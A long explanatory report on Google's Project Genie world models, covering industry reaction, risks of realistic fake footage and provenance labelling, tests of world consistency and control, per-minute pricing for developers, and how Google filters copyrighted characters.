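Responding to *2026 State of the Game Industry* (2026), an annual survey by the organisers of the GDC conference, a senior game artist in Ukraine wrote, "AI is theft. I have to use it, otherwise I'm gonna get fired." Peters and TechRadar both connected Project Genie to the same fear. They worried that executives might cut jobs in the expectation that later versions could replace a studio's artists, though they didn't argue that the January app could. Dayan saw a hint of this in the sell-off, and wrote that some investors dream of tools that could "do the work of hundreds".

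GDC surveyed more than 2,300 people in the games industry, with a stated margin of error of three percentage points. When asked "What impact do you think Generative AI is having on the game industry?", 52% said negative, 30% said mixed and 7% said positive. Negative answers were more common among people whose work is most like what Genie does, at 64% in visual and technical arts and 63% in game design and writing. Executives were more favourable, but only 19% of them chose "positive".

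GDC published its survey in the month the app opened and did not ask about Genie. Respondents mostly had other tools in mind. Among the 36% who used generative AI at work, 74% used ChatGPT, and the most common purpose was research or brainstorming. Only 5% of these users put AI into features players would encounter. Some respondents who disliked AI-generated art accepted AI for prototyping, which is one of the more realistic uses for Genie. Wccftech reported that Project Genie drew a considerable crowd in March, so people were curious about it despite the hostility to generative AI.

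The survey also has weaknesses. Its margin of error doesn't account for who chose to take part, and GDC acknowledges that the sample overrepresents people in North America and Western Europe. The share of negative answers rose from 18% in 2024 to 30% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, but GDC changed the survey this year and warns that comparisons with earlier years are unreliable. These problems are unlikely to reverse a gap as large as the one between 52% and 7%.

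The survey's evidence on actual job losses is less clear. In the previous two years, 28% of respondents had lost a job to layoffs. Among people affected by layoffs, 43% said their companies had cited restructuring, and only 6% said they had cited automation or AI. Companies may prefer not to mention AI, and some workers did blame it in their written answers. But most of these layoffs happened before anyone outside a small group could use Genie 3, so they can't show how Genie will affect employment.

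Workers may want more say in such decisions than they get from a software company's assurances. In its summary of the results, GDC (2026) reported that 82% of US respondents supported unions for game workers, but didn't link this to AI.

Moufarek replied that Google hoped Genie would help people imagine games that would be impossible without AI, and he encouraged developers to "play around" with it. Pascal Clarysse, another contributor to *Mobile Mavens*, expected Genie to save developers time if it succeeded. A studio can use that time to make a better game or to employ fewer people, and Google cannot control which it chooses. Google made both outcomes easier when it opened Genie 4 to outside developers in November.

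### Realistic scenes that could pass for footage

Days after the launch, a reporter for Starling Lab, a data integrity project of Stanford University and the University of Southern California, uploaded a photograph of migrant workers that Dorothea Lange took in the 1930s. Within seconds, the reporter was walking around inside the scene. A shack stood ahead, and when the reporter turned around, Genie 3 had generated a dusty landscape that Lange never photographed.

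Starling Lab's *World Model News* (2026) reported that the scene stayed coherent for about the first 30 seconds before the textures softened. That is long enough for a social media clip. The lab objected that the recording's file contained nothing to identify it as synthetic, and that viewers couldn't tell from the picture what came from Lange's photograph and what Genie had added. It also rejected Google's label: "Genie 3 is not a research demo anymore. It's a product."

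The SynthID watermark in Genie 4's video and audio partly addresses the first complaint. Someone who suspects a clip can check it for the watermark, but a person scrolling past won't see any sign that it is synthetic. Rivas and colleagues did not mention a watermark in the January announcement, and Starling Lab could not have seen an invisible one, so its test doesn't show whether Genie 3's recordings had one.

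SynthID doesn't resolve the second complaint. Genie generates every frame, including its version of Lange's shack, so a watermark can only mark the whole recording as AI-generated. A historian would want to know which photograph it started from. Starling Lab wanted Google to attach a content credential, a record of a file's origin that can include its source material, using an industry standard called C2PA. These records can disappear when someone copies or re-uploads the file, while a watermark in the picture itself is harder to lose, so Google could sensibly use both. Starling Lab made the same criticism of rival world models, which also lacked these records.

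The May update extended the problem from old photographs to real addresses by connecting Project Genie to Street View, which has 280 billion images according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind plugs Street View into its world model*. A user could start outside a real shop, record a flood or a fire that never happened, and post the video. The familiar shopfront would make the scene more believable, but also easier to check than one set in Lange's 1930s camp, because the street still exists and anyone can look it up.

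The release also raises a privacy question for anyone who lives on that street. Google requires locations to comply with its Street View policy, but that policy deals with photographs, and a generated scene can put new people and events outside a real home.

Genie 4 further strengthened Starling Lab's complaint by adding speech and more realistic pictures. Google DeepMind's own example prompts include the phrases "true found-footage feeling" and "no video game look". Such prompts suit filmmakers and make Genie's worlds harder to mistake for conventional games, but the same realism would also help a fake succeed.

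### Google's checks before and after release

Google DeepMind says it put Genie 4 through rigorous internal safety evaluations, applied safety rules similar to those for its other models, and gave the model to trusted testers first. It does not describe the evaluations or give any results on the model's page, so outsiders cannot judge how good the evaluations were.

Google also shortened the period of restricted testing, from more than five months for Genie 3 to about three weeks for Genie 4. It may have needed less time because it had learned from the earlier release, but Genie 4 can cause harm in more ways.

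Google's help page prohibits users from knowingly making harmful, illegal or inappropriate content, and mentions precautions for minors and uploaded photographs of people. Starling Lab's experience suggests that, at least in February, these precautions did not stop every photograph of real people. A user can flag an offensive result by opening the project and selecting the clip, but a person who appears in someone else's world probably won't have access to the project. They could report a legal issue instead, but Google's instructions for doing so also begin inside the app. They then have to choose the product from a list, where Project Genie comes under "Other".

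## Do generated worlds hold together and obey the player?

Journalists and subscribers started testing Project Genie's worlds as soon as the app opened. Most made a few worlds and described what happened, so their reports show what can go wrong but not how often. The testers judged four qualities that can vary separately.

In the shiba inu's meadow, fidelity means the world matches the prompt, so the character is a dog rather than a fox. Consistency means the cabin looks the same when the dog turns back to it. Physics covers whether the dog stops at the fence or passes through it. Control covers whether the dog goes left when the user presses A, and how soon. A world can match the prompt and still get the physics wrong, for example if the dog can walk through the cabin.

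Jay Peters of The Verge, who had early access, ran the best-known test. He made imitations of *Super Mario 64* and *Breath of the Wild*, and what Kotaku called an "odd amalgamation" of two *Metroid Prime* games. Kotaku and TechSpot retold his test, as did Staniszewski (2026) in a summary for a university writing course, so someone reading all three could mistake one reporter's experience for several.

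Other early users chose which results to share. Justine Moore tried dozens of prompts and shared what she called the "standout features" in a post that Gizmodo reproduced. The post shows how good Genie's worlds can look, but not how many of her prompts gave disappointing results.

### Following the prompt

A world can depart from the user's request in the sketch or after it. One tester asked for green hair and got purple because Nano Banana Pro had drawn it that way in the sketch. Aaron's Newsletter showed another sketch in which the stars did not quite look like stars. Its author expected such quirks to disappear, just as image generators have mostly stopped drawing hands with the wrong number of fingers. Users can correct a sketch before they enter the world.

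Users have less chance to correct Genie 3 if the world departs from the sketch, because they discover the problem only after the 60 seconds have started. On its October help page, Google listed worlds that don't look like the input image among the app's known issues.

Peters's Nintendo worlds were probably an easy test of fidelity, because so much footage of those games is online. Very little footage exists of anything like Google's cardboard box with two fat legs, so it is a harder test.

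### Turning back

The Verge found that Genie 3 sometimes lost the trail of paint in one of Google's sample worlds. This is a useful test of consistency because the user could have taken any route across the blank space, so the model can redraw the trail correctly only by using what it retains from earlier frames. If a tree disappears, the model can draw another plausible one and the user may not notice.

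Genie 3's visual memory covers about a minute, and a visit in January lasted no longer than that, so the paint should have stayed within the model's memory throughout. The model probably either failed to use the relevant frames or kept too little detail from them, so a longer memory alone might not have preserved the trail.

Starling Lab's world based on Dorothea Lange's photograph declined more gradually, with shapes becoming less definite as the textures softened. Starling Lab tested the app in its first week, so busy servers could explain the soft textures, but they less convincingly explain the changing shapes.

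By March, Google had improved the app's consistency, but TechSpot wrote that a scene reportedly held together for only about a minute before turning into "chaotic, hallucinated graphics". Google had earlier claimed that worlds stayed consistent for several minutes. Subscribers couldn't check this when every session ended after 60 seconds, but they can in Genie 3's new three-minute sessions. For example, a user could leave a trail of paint, explore somewhere else for two minutes and then go back to see if it is still there.

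A user who only turns round to check on objects will miss some kinds of drift, such as the gradual darkening that Google warns about. If each frame were 0.05% darker than the one before, nobody would notice the change between frames, but after 1,440 frames the picture would lose about half its brightness. The cabin would still match the fence beside it, because everything would darken together. Comparing the first and last frames of the downloaded recording would reveal the change.

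Despite these faults, Genie 3 improved on earlier systems. HotHardware called it an impressive technical achievement, especially compared with AI-generated imitations of *Doom* and *Minecraft* that barely kept track of their surroundings.

### Gravity and collisions

TechSpot reported at launch that motion or gravity looked unrealistic in some worlds. Users can judge the realism for themselves in Google's gallery. In one world, they steer a silver ball into yellow balls and can check the reflections on its surface. The paint world partly tests how water behaves.

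An object in a generated world can look right and still move wrongly. Falling is one of the easier motions to check, and anyone with a downloaded recording can do it by counting frames. Ignoring air resistance, an object dropped from any height should cover only a quarter of the distance in the first half of the time. If it is already halfway down by then, the model may be moving it at a constant speed instead of accelerating it. The total time doesn't prove much. On Earth, a ball dropped from two metres lands after about 0.64 seconds, which is 15 frames at Genie 3's frame rate, but a user can't be sure how big anything is in a generated world.

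The silver ball allows a similar check. If it hits a yellow ball twice as fast at the same angle, the yellow ball should move away about twice as fast.

### Pressing the keys

Kotaku reported that basic controls such as moving and jumping worked in Peters's test, but according to Staniszewski, Peters noticed input lag. Gizmodo reported that users had complained of lag, and TweakTown's *Gaming stocks tumble after Google shows Project Genie's real-time AI-generated 3D worlds* (2026) described the latency as "anything but responsive or smooth".

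The agreement makes it fairly certain that users could feel the delay, but a measurement would be more useful than a description. A tester could film the keyboard and screen together with a phone at 240 frames per second, then count the frames between the key press and the response. Each frame lasts about four milliseconds. People in several places would need to do this, because the delay depends partly on how far they are from Google's computers.

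The lag matters more in some worlds than in others. In one of Google's gallery worlds, the user steers a snowmobile around obstacles in a city of ice. If the snowmobile is travelling at 36 kilometres per hour and takes 0.3 seconds to respond, it will go three metres before starting to turn. Someone exploring a library on foot might hardly notice the same delay.

Faster computing could shorten a delay, but it wouldn't stop a dog from running backwards, because that happens when the model predicts the wrong result of a key press. Genie 3 is meant to simulate the real world, but Google's advice for unresponsive characters is to make a realistic scene look more like a game. This suggests that the model connects keys to movements more reliably in game-like scenes, perhaps because game footage often shows one character near the middle of the screen responding to a player.

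The table compares these early findings about Genie 3 with the warnings Google published in January (Rivas and colleagues) and on its October help page.

| Quality | What worked | What went wrong | What Google warned about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Peters got recognisable imitations of games | Sketches had purple hair instead of green, and odd stars | January: worlds may not follow prompts or images |
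| Consistency | Starling Lab's scene was coherent for about 30 seconds | Peters lost part of a paint trail; Starling Lab saw shapes degrade | Not in January's list; October: worlds may get darker |
| Physics | Peters's character could glide through the air | TechSpot reported unrealistic motion or gravity in some worlds | January: worlds may not follow real-world physics |
| Control | Peters could move and jump | Peters and other users noticed lag | January: weak control and high latency; October: characters may run backwards |

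Google's January list predicted most of these problems, but not the loss of consistency.

### What viewers noticed in Genie 4's footage

Viewers started looking for mistakes in Genie 4's worlds as soon as Google published its demonstrations in October. Popular AI collected three examples from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. In a scene where the user rides a dragon, a second castle appears as the camera moves. A castle tower changes from square to round within about 11 seconds. In a scene set in Hong Kong, a motorcyclist starts without a helmet and later has one.

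The second castle is the weakest of these examples. It may be a failure of fidelity, because Google's prompt asked for one huge castle. But a landscape can contain a castle that the camera hasn't shown yet, so it would be a failure of consistency only if the camera had already shown that place without one. The tower is a stronger example because towers don't change shape.

Google DeepMind's prompt specifies that the man driving the motorcycle has no helmet and that the woman behind him wears one. If the driver is the one who gained a helmet, Genie 4 failed both to follow the prompt and to keep him the same. This is possibly because most motorcyclists in its training footage wore helmets, and the model drifted towards what was more common. Unusual details, such as a dog having three legs, would then be more likely to change than ordinary ones.

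Google DeepMind's other example prompts also hint at this kind of drift. In the prompt for a stained-glass landscape, the writers specify that everything must stay glass "at all times", then separately rule out real grass, normal sky and normal water. In another, for an illustrated city, they rule out realistic rendering and say that the cars must not all be taxis and the people must not all look identical. They may simply have been cautious, but these are odd things to specify unless earlier attempts had gone wrong.

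Viewers are also more likely to notice some errors than others. Errors involving a castle or a helmet are easy to spot, but errors in a crowd are harder to see. Another of Google's demonstrations shows a Japanese railway platform full of passengers. If one passenger walks behind a pillar and a different one comes out, the scene still looks normal. Popular AI points out that a plausible replacement isn't enough if the original person has disappeared. The three published examples therefore probably understate how many things changed.

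The sequences don't show how often Genie 4 makes such mistakes in ordinary use. According to Popular AI, Google shortened them, so viewers couldn't see a complete session.

Google DeepMind warns of drifting details and objects, which supports what the viewers saw. It also says that Genie 4's sound is not always accurate. The model has trouble with several independent agents, which could also affect a scene like the dragon race, where other riders compete with the user.

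A live prompt can also change parts of the world that the user wanted to keep. A user who asks for snow can easily see whether it falls, but would also have to check whether the fence is still there afterwards. Gemini can monitor whether Genie 4 has carried out the requested steps, but a model could complete every step and still remove the fence.

### How to test the worlds properly

Popular AI notes that Google's launch examples didn't include a reproducible physics benchmark comparing the model's predictions with measurements of real motion. It suggests some simple tests. A tester could put an object behind a wall, walk away and return to see whether the same object is still there. The tester could also repeat a collision under different conditions, or have an agent pick something up, put it down and come back to it after doing other things.

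Checkers would be another good test. Google has used Genie 4 and Gemini to simulate a humanoid robot playing the game, according to Popular AI. The game starts with 24 pieces, and each should stay on its square until a player moves or captures it. A piece that changed squares by itself would be a clear error, which an observer could identify without judging whether the scene looked realistic.

The number of attempts matters in any test. If a model loses the object behind the wall in one visit out of ten, a journalist who tries it ten times has about a 35% chance of seeing no failures. That journalist could reasonably, but wrongly, report that the problem is solved. Another might see three failures and call the same model unreliable.

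Comparing models takes even more attempts. If Genie 3 failed 20% of the time and Genie 4 only 10%, a tester would need about 200 visits with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. At a minute per visit, those 400 visits would take less than seven hours, plus time for queuing and creating the worlds. The tester should alternate between the two models, so that busy servers affect both equally, and count every failed visit.

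## Why sessions are short and what a minute costs

Project Genie's sessions are short because each one ties up expensive hardware and because the worlds get worse the longer they run. Google has relaxed the original 60-second limit for Genie 3, but so far not for Genie 4 in the app. Since November it has also sold Genie 4 to outside developers by the second, so the price of a minute in a generated world is now public.

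### A chip for every visitor

*I built marshmallow castles in Google's new AI world generator* reports Shlomi Fruchter's explanation for the limit. Google dedicates a chip to each user's session while they are using the app, so it limited session length to give more people a turn.

Chatbot users can share hardware more easily than Genie users can. A chatbot's user spends much of the time reading and typing, and the same chip can work on other people's answers in the meantime. Genie has to generate 24 frames every second even if the character is standing still, so the hardware stays busy until the session ends. A single chip can therefore serve at most 60 people an hour if sessions last one minute, or 20 if they last three.

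The app has shown signs of a capacity shortage. Google makes users queue, and it lists too many people generating worlds at once as one reason a world may fail to appear.

"A chip" may be a simplification, though. Jack Parker-Holder told heise online that a cluster of Google's TPUs generates the frames. Google hasn't disclosed how many chips each visitor occupies, and the cost of a session depends heavily on that number.

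### How long a world lasts

Scarce hardware doesn't fully explain the limits. Developers pay for Genie 4 by the second but can't keep a session open for more than 120 seconds, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), a Chinese news report on the developer launch. Google would presumably sell them longer sessions if the worlds stayed coherent for longer.

The worlds probably lose consistency because memory is limited. WN Hub's *Genie's third-generation world models developed by Google tend to experience performance degradation*, a report on Google's GDC talk in March, attributed Genie 3's loss of consistency after about a minute to memory constraints. 凤凰网 describes Genie 4 as working from a rolling window, which keeps the latest stretch of the session and drops the oldest frames as new ones arrive. This limits the computation per frame, so the model could in principle run all day,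 but it couldn't use anything that had left the window. A longer window would need more memory and computation for every frame, but the model would have no extra time to produce each one.

Published figures for how long Genie's worlds last appear to conflict, partly because some refer to how long a world's quality holds up and others to when Google ends the session.

| Model | Published figure | What it describes |
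|---|---|---|
| Genie 2 | About 20 seconds | When worlds typically degraded, as Parker-Holder told a16z speedrun |
| Genie 3, August 2025 | "A few minutes" | Consistency claimed by Parker-Holder and Fruchter |
| Genie 3, January 2026 | 60 seconds | Limit on a session in the app |
| Genie 3, March 2026 | About a minute | Consistency reported from the GDC talk |
| Genie 3, November 2026 | Three minutes | New limit in the app |
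| Genie 4, October 2026 | Up to two minutes | Consistency reported by Gangwar |
| Genie 4, app and model page | About a minute | Continuous interaction that Google DeepMind says the model supports |
| Genie 4, developer service | 120 seconds | Limit on a session |

The Genie 4 figures are fairly consistent. 凤凰网 reported that Google tells developers in its documentation that coherence is best in the first 45 to 90 seconds. "Around a minute" falls inside that range, and the developer service ends sessions at two minutes. Gangwar's figure is therefore probably a maximum, and users can expect faults before then.

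The GDC figure matches the length of Genie 3's visual memory, while the "few minutes" in the announcement probably refers to general consistency. WN Hub reported that earlier prototypes stayed consistent for only a few seconds, whereas TechSpot said this of the initial Genie 3 release. WN Hub's account is more plausible because Google had already shown much longer recordings when it announced Genie 3.

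Oddly, the older model, Genie 3, now gets longer sessions than Genie 4. Google hasn't explained why, but Genie 4 also has to generate sound and work with Gemini to plan events. Google may also have made Genie 3 cheaper to run since January.

### What developers pay

Google charges developers $17.50 per million tokens for Genie 4's video, including stereo sound, according to 凤凰网, which cited Google's official pricing. Each frame counts as 240 tokens, and the model generates 24 frames per second, so the cost works out as follows:

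- 240 × 24 = 5,760 tokens per second
- 5,760 × $17.50 ÷ 1,000,000 = about $0.10 per second
- $0.1008 × 60 = $6.05 per minute
- $6.05 × 60 = about $363 per hour

The prompt costs almost nothing by comparison. Google charges $1.50 per million tokens for text and reference images, so even a description of several hundred words costs less than a tenth of a cent.

To get an hour, a developer would have to run 30 separate two-minute sessions at $12.10 each. Each would start afresh because the service can't reopen a session that has ended.

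If a player closes the web page or loses the connection, Google's servers don't immediately stop generating the world or charging for it. The developer's software has to send a command to finish or cancel the session. If a player gives up after ten seconds, but the software never sends the command and the session runs to its limit, it will cost $12.10 instead of $1.01.

Quotas restrict developers further. 凤凰网 reported that there is no free tier and that the three paid tiers allow two, five and ten sessions at once, with 50, 250 and 1,000 requests a day. If a developer on the highest tier released a Genie game and 1,000 people wanted to play it for two minutes each, the last group would wait more than three hours, because only ten could play at a time. The developer would owe Google about $12,100, and the sessions would use up the day's quota if each counted as one request.

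These limits suit a prototype or a small demonstration. A popular game would need far more capacity, and the developer would have to earn more than $6 from every minute of play just to pay Google.

### Subscriptions and ordinary games

At the developer price, the $200 monthly fee for Google AI Ultra would buy 33 minutes of Genie 4. Slightly more than one visit a day would use up the whole fee, before the subscriber used anything else in the plan. The $19.99 Pro subscription would buy just over three minutes, which is probably why Google has started a waitlist for Pro subscribers.

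An ordinary game is much cheaper. A player who buys a $70 game and plays it for 30 hours pays $2.33 an hour. Thirty hours of Genie 4 at the developer price would cost almost $10,900.

Cloud gaming is a closer comparison, because it also runs in a data centre and streams pictures to the player. Someone who used a $20-a-month service for 20 hours a month would pay $1 an hour, less than 1/300 of Genie 4's price. Cloud gaming needs much less computation, since the server runs a finished game instead of predicting every frame.

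Many ordinary games also have a sharper picture. The developer version of Genie 4 keeps Genie 3's resolution and frame rate, according to 凤凰网. A game running at 1080p and 60 frames per second displays 5.6 times as many pixels each second. If Genie's price rose in proportion, a minute at that quality would cost about $34.

For some other uses, $6 a minute is cheap. A film director could walk through a dozen versions of a set for less than the cost of building a model of one. Training agents is expensive because it takes so many attempts. A million attempts of 30 seconds each would cost about $3 million at the developer price. A large AI company could afford that, but most university laboratories could not, so cost may limit how many practice worlds they can use.

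### Why the price doesn't reveal Google's cost

Google seems to have taken Genie 4's price from its video generator, Gemini Omni Flash. In July, *Gemini Omni Flash pricing* (Kira, 2026), a guide for customers, listed the same $17.50 per million tokens for the generator. A second of video counted as 5,792 tokens, almost the same as a second of Genie 4, and also cost about $0.10. In August, eesel AI's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash pricing* listed the same charges for the generator's next version, including those for input and text output.

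In July, the video generator made clips of up to ten seconds, and its users could wait for them. Genie 4 has to respond to a player in real time for up to two minutes. A second of each is unlikely to cost Google the same amount, so Google probably applied a price that its customers already knew.

Google's other prices also show how loosely price can follow cost. The price of text from Gemini 4 Argon doubled from $10 to $20 per million tokens on December 1 because a promotion had ended, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Pricing*. The cost of running the model surely didn't double overnight. Customers who want priority pay $36 for the same amount, and those who can wait pay $10. Google can delay their work until it has spare chips, but it has to run a Genie session while the player is playing.

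This leaves a wide range of possible costs. Suppose a chip costs Google $5 an hour, including electricity and its share of the building. If each session uses one chip, a minute costs Google about 8 cents, and the developer price is more than 70 times as high. If each session uses 100 chips, a minute costs $8.33, and Google loses money on every sale. Neither figure includes the cost of developing the model or the cost of the Gemini models that help run it.

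Idle hardware also adds to the cost. Google needs enough chips for its busiest hours, and it can't easily fill the quiet hours with players from elsewhere. 凤凰网, citing Google's guidance via the technology site Unite.AI, reported that Genie 4 responds to a key in roughly 0.2 to 0.5 seconds on a good connection, but that the controls become noticeably sluggish if a signal takes more than 150 milliseconds to reach the data centre and return. Google currently runs the developer service only from the United States, so chips that are free there overnight are of little use to players on the other side of the world, though Google could give them other work.

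凤凰网 says Project Genie uses only American data centres because it is sensitive to delay. That seems backwards, because delay increases with distance, so the service would benefit from data centres in more countries. The reason may instead be that Google has not yet set aside enough chips elsewhere.

### How quickly the price could fall

On November 5, Google released its video generator Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash at $0.07 per second for 720p video, 30% less than the previous version, according to gen-ai.news' *Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash stretches AI video clips to 15 seconds* (2026). Two weeks later, Google opened Genie 4 to developers at the previous version's rate of $0.10 per second, so Genie 4 now costs 44% more per second than Omni 1.2 Flash. The same 30% cut would lower Genie 4's price to $4.23 a minute.

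The video price fell about four months after Kira's guide. If Genie's price fell by 30% every four months, a minute would cost about $2.07 after one year and 71 cents after two. At 71 cents a minute, an hour would still cost about $43. Reaching the $1 an hour of the cloud gaming example would take more than five years. One price cut for a different kind of model is weak evidence for this forecast, but the calculation shows roughly how far the price has to fall before long games become practical.

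Some ways of saving money on video don't work for Genie. Users of the video generator can make cheap drafts at low resolution and improve only the clip they want to keep, gen-ai.news reported. Genie players see each frame as soon as the model makes it, so they can't start with a draft. Developers can't choose a lower frame rate to save money either.

The Genie models' speed has risen much faster than the video generator's price has fallen. But part of Genie 3's 1,500-fold gain in speed over the first Genie may have come from more or better chips, so the cost per pixel could have fallen by much less.

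Google could also use any savings to improve the worlds instead of lowering the price. In November, it tripled the length of Genie 3's sessions and left the subscription at $200.

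## Can copyrighted characters be kept out of user-made worlds?

Google can keep some copyrighted characters out of Project Genie, but at launch it did so inconsistently. The app blocked a reporter's world with Donald Duck and Goofy, yet let the same reporter play as Nintendo's Mario and Link. A legal letter that Disney had sent Google seven weeks earlier probably explains the difference better than technology does.

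### What Google blocked at launch

Jay Peters of The Verge imitated three Nintendo series without trouble. His version of *Breath of the Wild* briefly had two Links. He then tried *Kingdom Hearts*, a series that combines Disney and Square Enix characters. He named several of them in his prompt, and the app wouldn't generate the world.

Peters replaced the names with descriptions. This time the app drew a preview containing what he called "dead ringers" for five characters, including Donald, Goofy and the series' hero, Sora. But when he tried to enter the world, the app blocked him.

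This suggests that Google had at least two checks, one probably on the text and another between the preview and the world. Google hasn't said whether the later check examined the picture or applied a stricter rule to the same words.

Peters asked why he could use Nintendo's characters. Google's Diego Rivas replied that the app was "designed to follow prompts a user provides" and that Google was monitoring its use closely. This doesn't explain why the app hadn't followed the prompt for Donald Duck. Shortly before Peters published his article, the app stopped making worlds based on *Super Mario 64*, citing the "interests of third-party content providers". He didn't report a similar block on his *Zelda* or *Metroid* worlds. Google could evidently block a game within days, and the timing suggests that Peters's questions contributed to the decision.

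TechCrunch's reporter couldn't make Disney-related worlds either, and she connected this to Disney's letter in *I built marshmallow castles in Google's new AI world generator*. Phillips (2026) wrote in IGN's *Google AI Project Genie Allows You to Create Playable Worlds From Prompts* that the app launched with "a telling lack of restrictions" on copyrighted material. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because TechCrunch was writing about Disney and IGN mainly about Nintendo.

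Subscribers soon made their own imitations. GAMINGbible's *Someone Just 'Created' an AI Pokémon Game, Thanks I Hate It* described a clip that looked like a Pokémon game running at ten frames per second, with pieces of the landscape disappearing and reappearing. ScreenHub's *Google's Project Genie AI game creation tool is already sparking copyright takedowns* reported that copyright holders were getting some clips taken down, though many stayed online. Nintendo Life's headline asked when Nintendo's "legal ninjas" would strike, so the company had evidently taken no public action by then.

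### Disney's letter and what followed

Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter in December 2025, accusing it of using Disney characters both to train AI models and in the models' output. Disney named franchises including *Frozen*, *Star Wars*, Marvel and *Moana*, according to Android Central's *Disney hits Google with a cease-and-desist over AI copyright claims*.

Disney complained before Project Genie opened, but its complaint covered Google's image generator Nano Banana, and Project Genie uses Nano Banana Pro to draw its previews. TheWrap's *Disney Sends Cease and Desist Letter to Google Alleging Copyright Infringement* reported that Disney also said Google had "refused to implement any technological measures" against infringement, even though competitors used them. Disney demanded that Google prevent further infringing outputs and identify which Disney works it had used for training.

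Bob Iger, Disney's chief executive, said the company had raised its concerns with Google first, but "the conversations didn't bear fruit", according to AllEars' *Disney Sends Cease and Desist to Google Over the Use of AI* (2025). Axios' *Disney sends cease-and-desist to Google, alleging copyright infringement* (2025) reported that Disney agreed a deal with OpenAI, which ran the video generator Sora, at about the same time, so Disney wasn't against AI-generated versions of its characters in principle. Axios also reported that a similar letter in September had made the chatbot company Character.AI change how it used Disney's characters.

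Google removed the AI-generated videos that Disney had flagged. In a statement quoted in HotHardware's *Disney Hits Google With Cease & Desist Claiming AI Copyright*, Google also pointed to two controls, Google-Extended and Content ID. Neither does much to keep copyrighted characters out of Project Genie. Google-Extended lets website owners keep their own pages out of AI training, but Disney can't use it to exclude pictures of Elsa that fans post on other sites. Content ID compares videos uploaded to YouTube with reference files from copyright holders, so it works only after someone has posted a video there, and a newly generated scene may not match any existing footage.

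By February, Google was blocking many prompts for Disney characters in Gemini and Nano Banana. TechRadar's *Disney just shut down AI image prompts for its characters* gave Yoda and Elsa as examples. But in *Google Gemini Blocking Disney-Related Generative Content, But Testing Proves Otherwise*, Haughton reported still getting some Disney images from Gemini "without issue".

Disney does not appear to have sued Google. More recently, unnamed sources have said that Google executives approached several studios for permission to train on their films but have no official agreement with Disney so far. If a Disney licence also covered characters, Google's filters would have to allow Elsa in some worlds, on whatever terms Disney set, while still blocking Mario.

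### Where a filter can act

Checking the text prompt takes the least computation, because Google can reject it before generating a picture. A simple filter compares the prompt with a list of names. But "Link" and "Cloud", the names of two characters in Peters's tests, are also ordinary English words, and a crude filter would reject a prompt for a cloud over a meadow. A language model can judge from the context whether the user means the character.

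Descriptions are harder to judge than names. A filter can easily find the name of Sherlock Holmes, to take an example that is out of copyright, but a user might instead ask for a thin Victorian detective with a pipe and a deerstalker hat. Nobody owns detectives, pipes or hats, and only the combination suggests Holmes. If the filter blocked that combination, it would also block people who wanted a detective of their own.

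The image model makes this worse by filling in whatever the user leaves out. If most of the Victorian detectives in its training pictures are Holmes, it may draw Holmes for a user who never thought of him. Film studios made a related complaint about Hailuo AI, a video generator from the Chinese company MiniMax. *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, reports their allegation that Hailuo's pictures of their characters often had costumes, accessories and backgrounds "beyond what was specified in the prompt". The prompt therefore doesn't always indicate which character will appear.

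A user can bring in a character by uploading a picture, without describing it in words. The Verge mentioned photographing a child's favourite toy and using it to start a world, and many favourite toys are Disney or Nintendo characters. Google can check uploads for known characters, but it can't tell from a picture whether the uploader has permission to use them, so the same filter might stop a Nintendo artist from using Nintendo's own design.

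The preview is a better place to look for a character that the user described, because the image model has drawn it by then. A typical image filter converts the picture into a list of numbers and measures how close it is to pictures of known characters. Google would have to decide how close a picture must be to count as a match. It would also need pictures to compare with. These are much easier to find for Mario than for the hero of a small studio's first game, so this kind of filter is likely to protect the largest companies best.

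Even an accurate filter would annoy many users who had done nothing wrong. Suppose that one in 100 previews contains a protected character, and that a filter catches 95% of these but also wrongly blocks 2% of the others. Out of 10,000 previews, it would block 95 with protected characters and miss five. It would also block 198 harmless ones, about two-thirds of all the previews it blocked. Google could loosen the filter to block fewer harmless previews, but more protected characters would then get through.

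In January, users couldn't add anything by text after the preview, so checking the preview image covered most of the risk. Genie 4 users can add characters while the world is running. Google can check each new request the same way it checks the original prompt, but the model still determines what the new character looks like, and no preview shows it. To be sure the character isn't a copyrighted one, Google would have to check the generated frames.

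A one-minute visit has 1,440 frames. If a filter wrongly flagged one harmless frame in 100,000, and its mistakes were independent, it would interrupt about one harmless visit in 70. Checking one frame per second would reduce this to about one in 1,700, but a character could then be on screen for up to a second before the next check. Holding back every frame until it passed would also add to the lag that players already complain about. Google could instead show frames immediately and end the session when the filter flags one, but the user's recording might already contain the character.

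Genie 4's sound needs checking too. A character could look original and still sing a copyrighted song.

### Whether an imitation infringes

US copyright covers some characters as well as the films and games they appear in. The judge in the MiniMax case relied on *DC Comics v. Towle*, an earlier decision about Batmobile replicas, which held that copyright extends to "sufficiently distinctive" elements of a work. According to Loeb & Loeb, the judge found that dozens of the studios' characters met this standard. Mario very probably would too. The general idea of a plumber who jumps on things would not, because copyright protects only the way an idea is expressed.

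A world can therefore borrow a lot from a game without infringing. Anyone may make a world in which a hero glides from a cliff over green hills. The risk rises as the hero's face, clothes and equipment get closer to Link's, and a court would compare the two characters to decide whether they were substantially similar. Peters's worlds played badly, but that wouldn't help much, since a poor copy of Link can still infringe. A user might have a better defence if the world was a parody, which US law sometimes allows as fair use.

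Whether Google lawfully trained Genie on copyrighted material is a separate question from whether a user's world infringes. Even if Google had trained the model entirely on licensed footage that contained no Disney characters, a user could still upload a photograph of an Elsa doll and walk around as Elsa, and the result might infringe. And if a court ruled that the training was unlawful, the shiba inu in its meadow still wouldn't be a copy of anyone's character.

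But a model's output can affect a lawsuit over its training data. AI companies often defend training as fair use, and law professor Matthew Sag told Fortune (2025) that this defence "begins to just crumble" if a model memorises too much of its training material and reproduces it. He thinks the crucial issue will be whether models reproduce substantial parts of works in everyday use. This gives Google a reason to filter characters even if it is confident that its training was legal.

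### Whether the user or Google is responsible

Rivas told The Verge that the app follows the user's prompts, which suggests the defence that the user chose Mario. Disney and Universal rejected this reasoning when they sued Midjourney, which sells an AI image generator. They argued that Midjourney itself creates and distributes the copies, even though users write the prompts, according to the Center for Art Law's *Framing the Future* (2025). This is a claim of direct infringement, meaning that the company did the copying itself.

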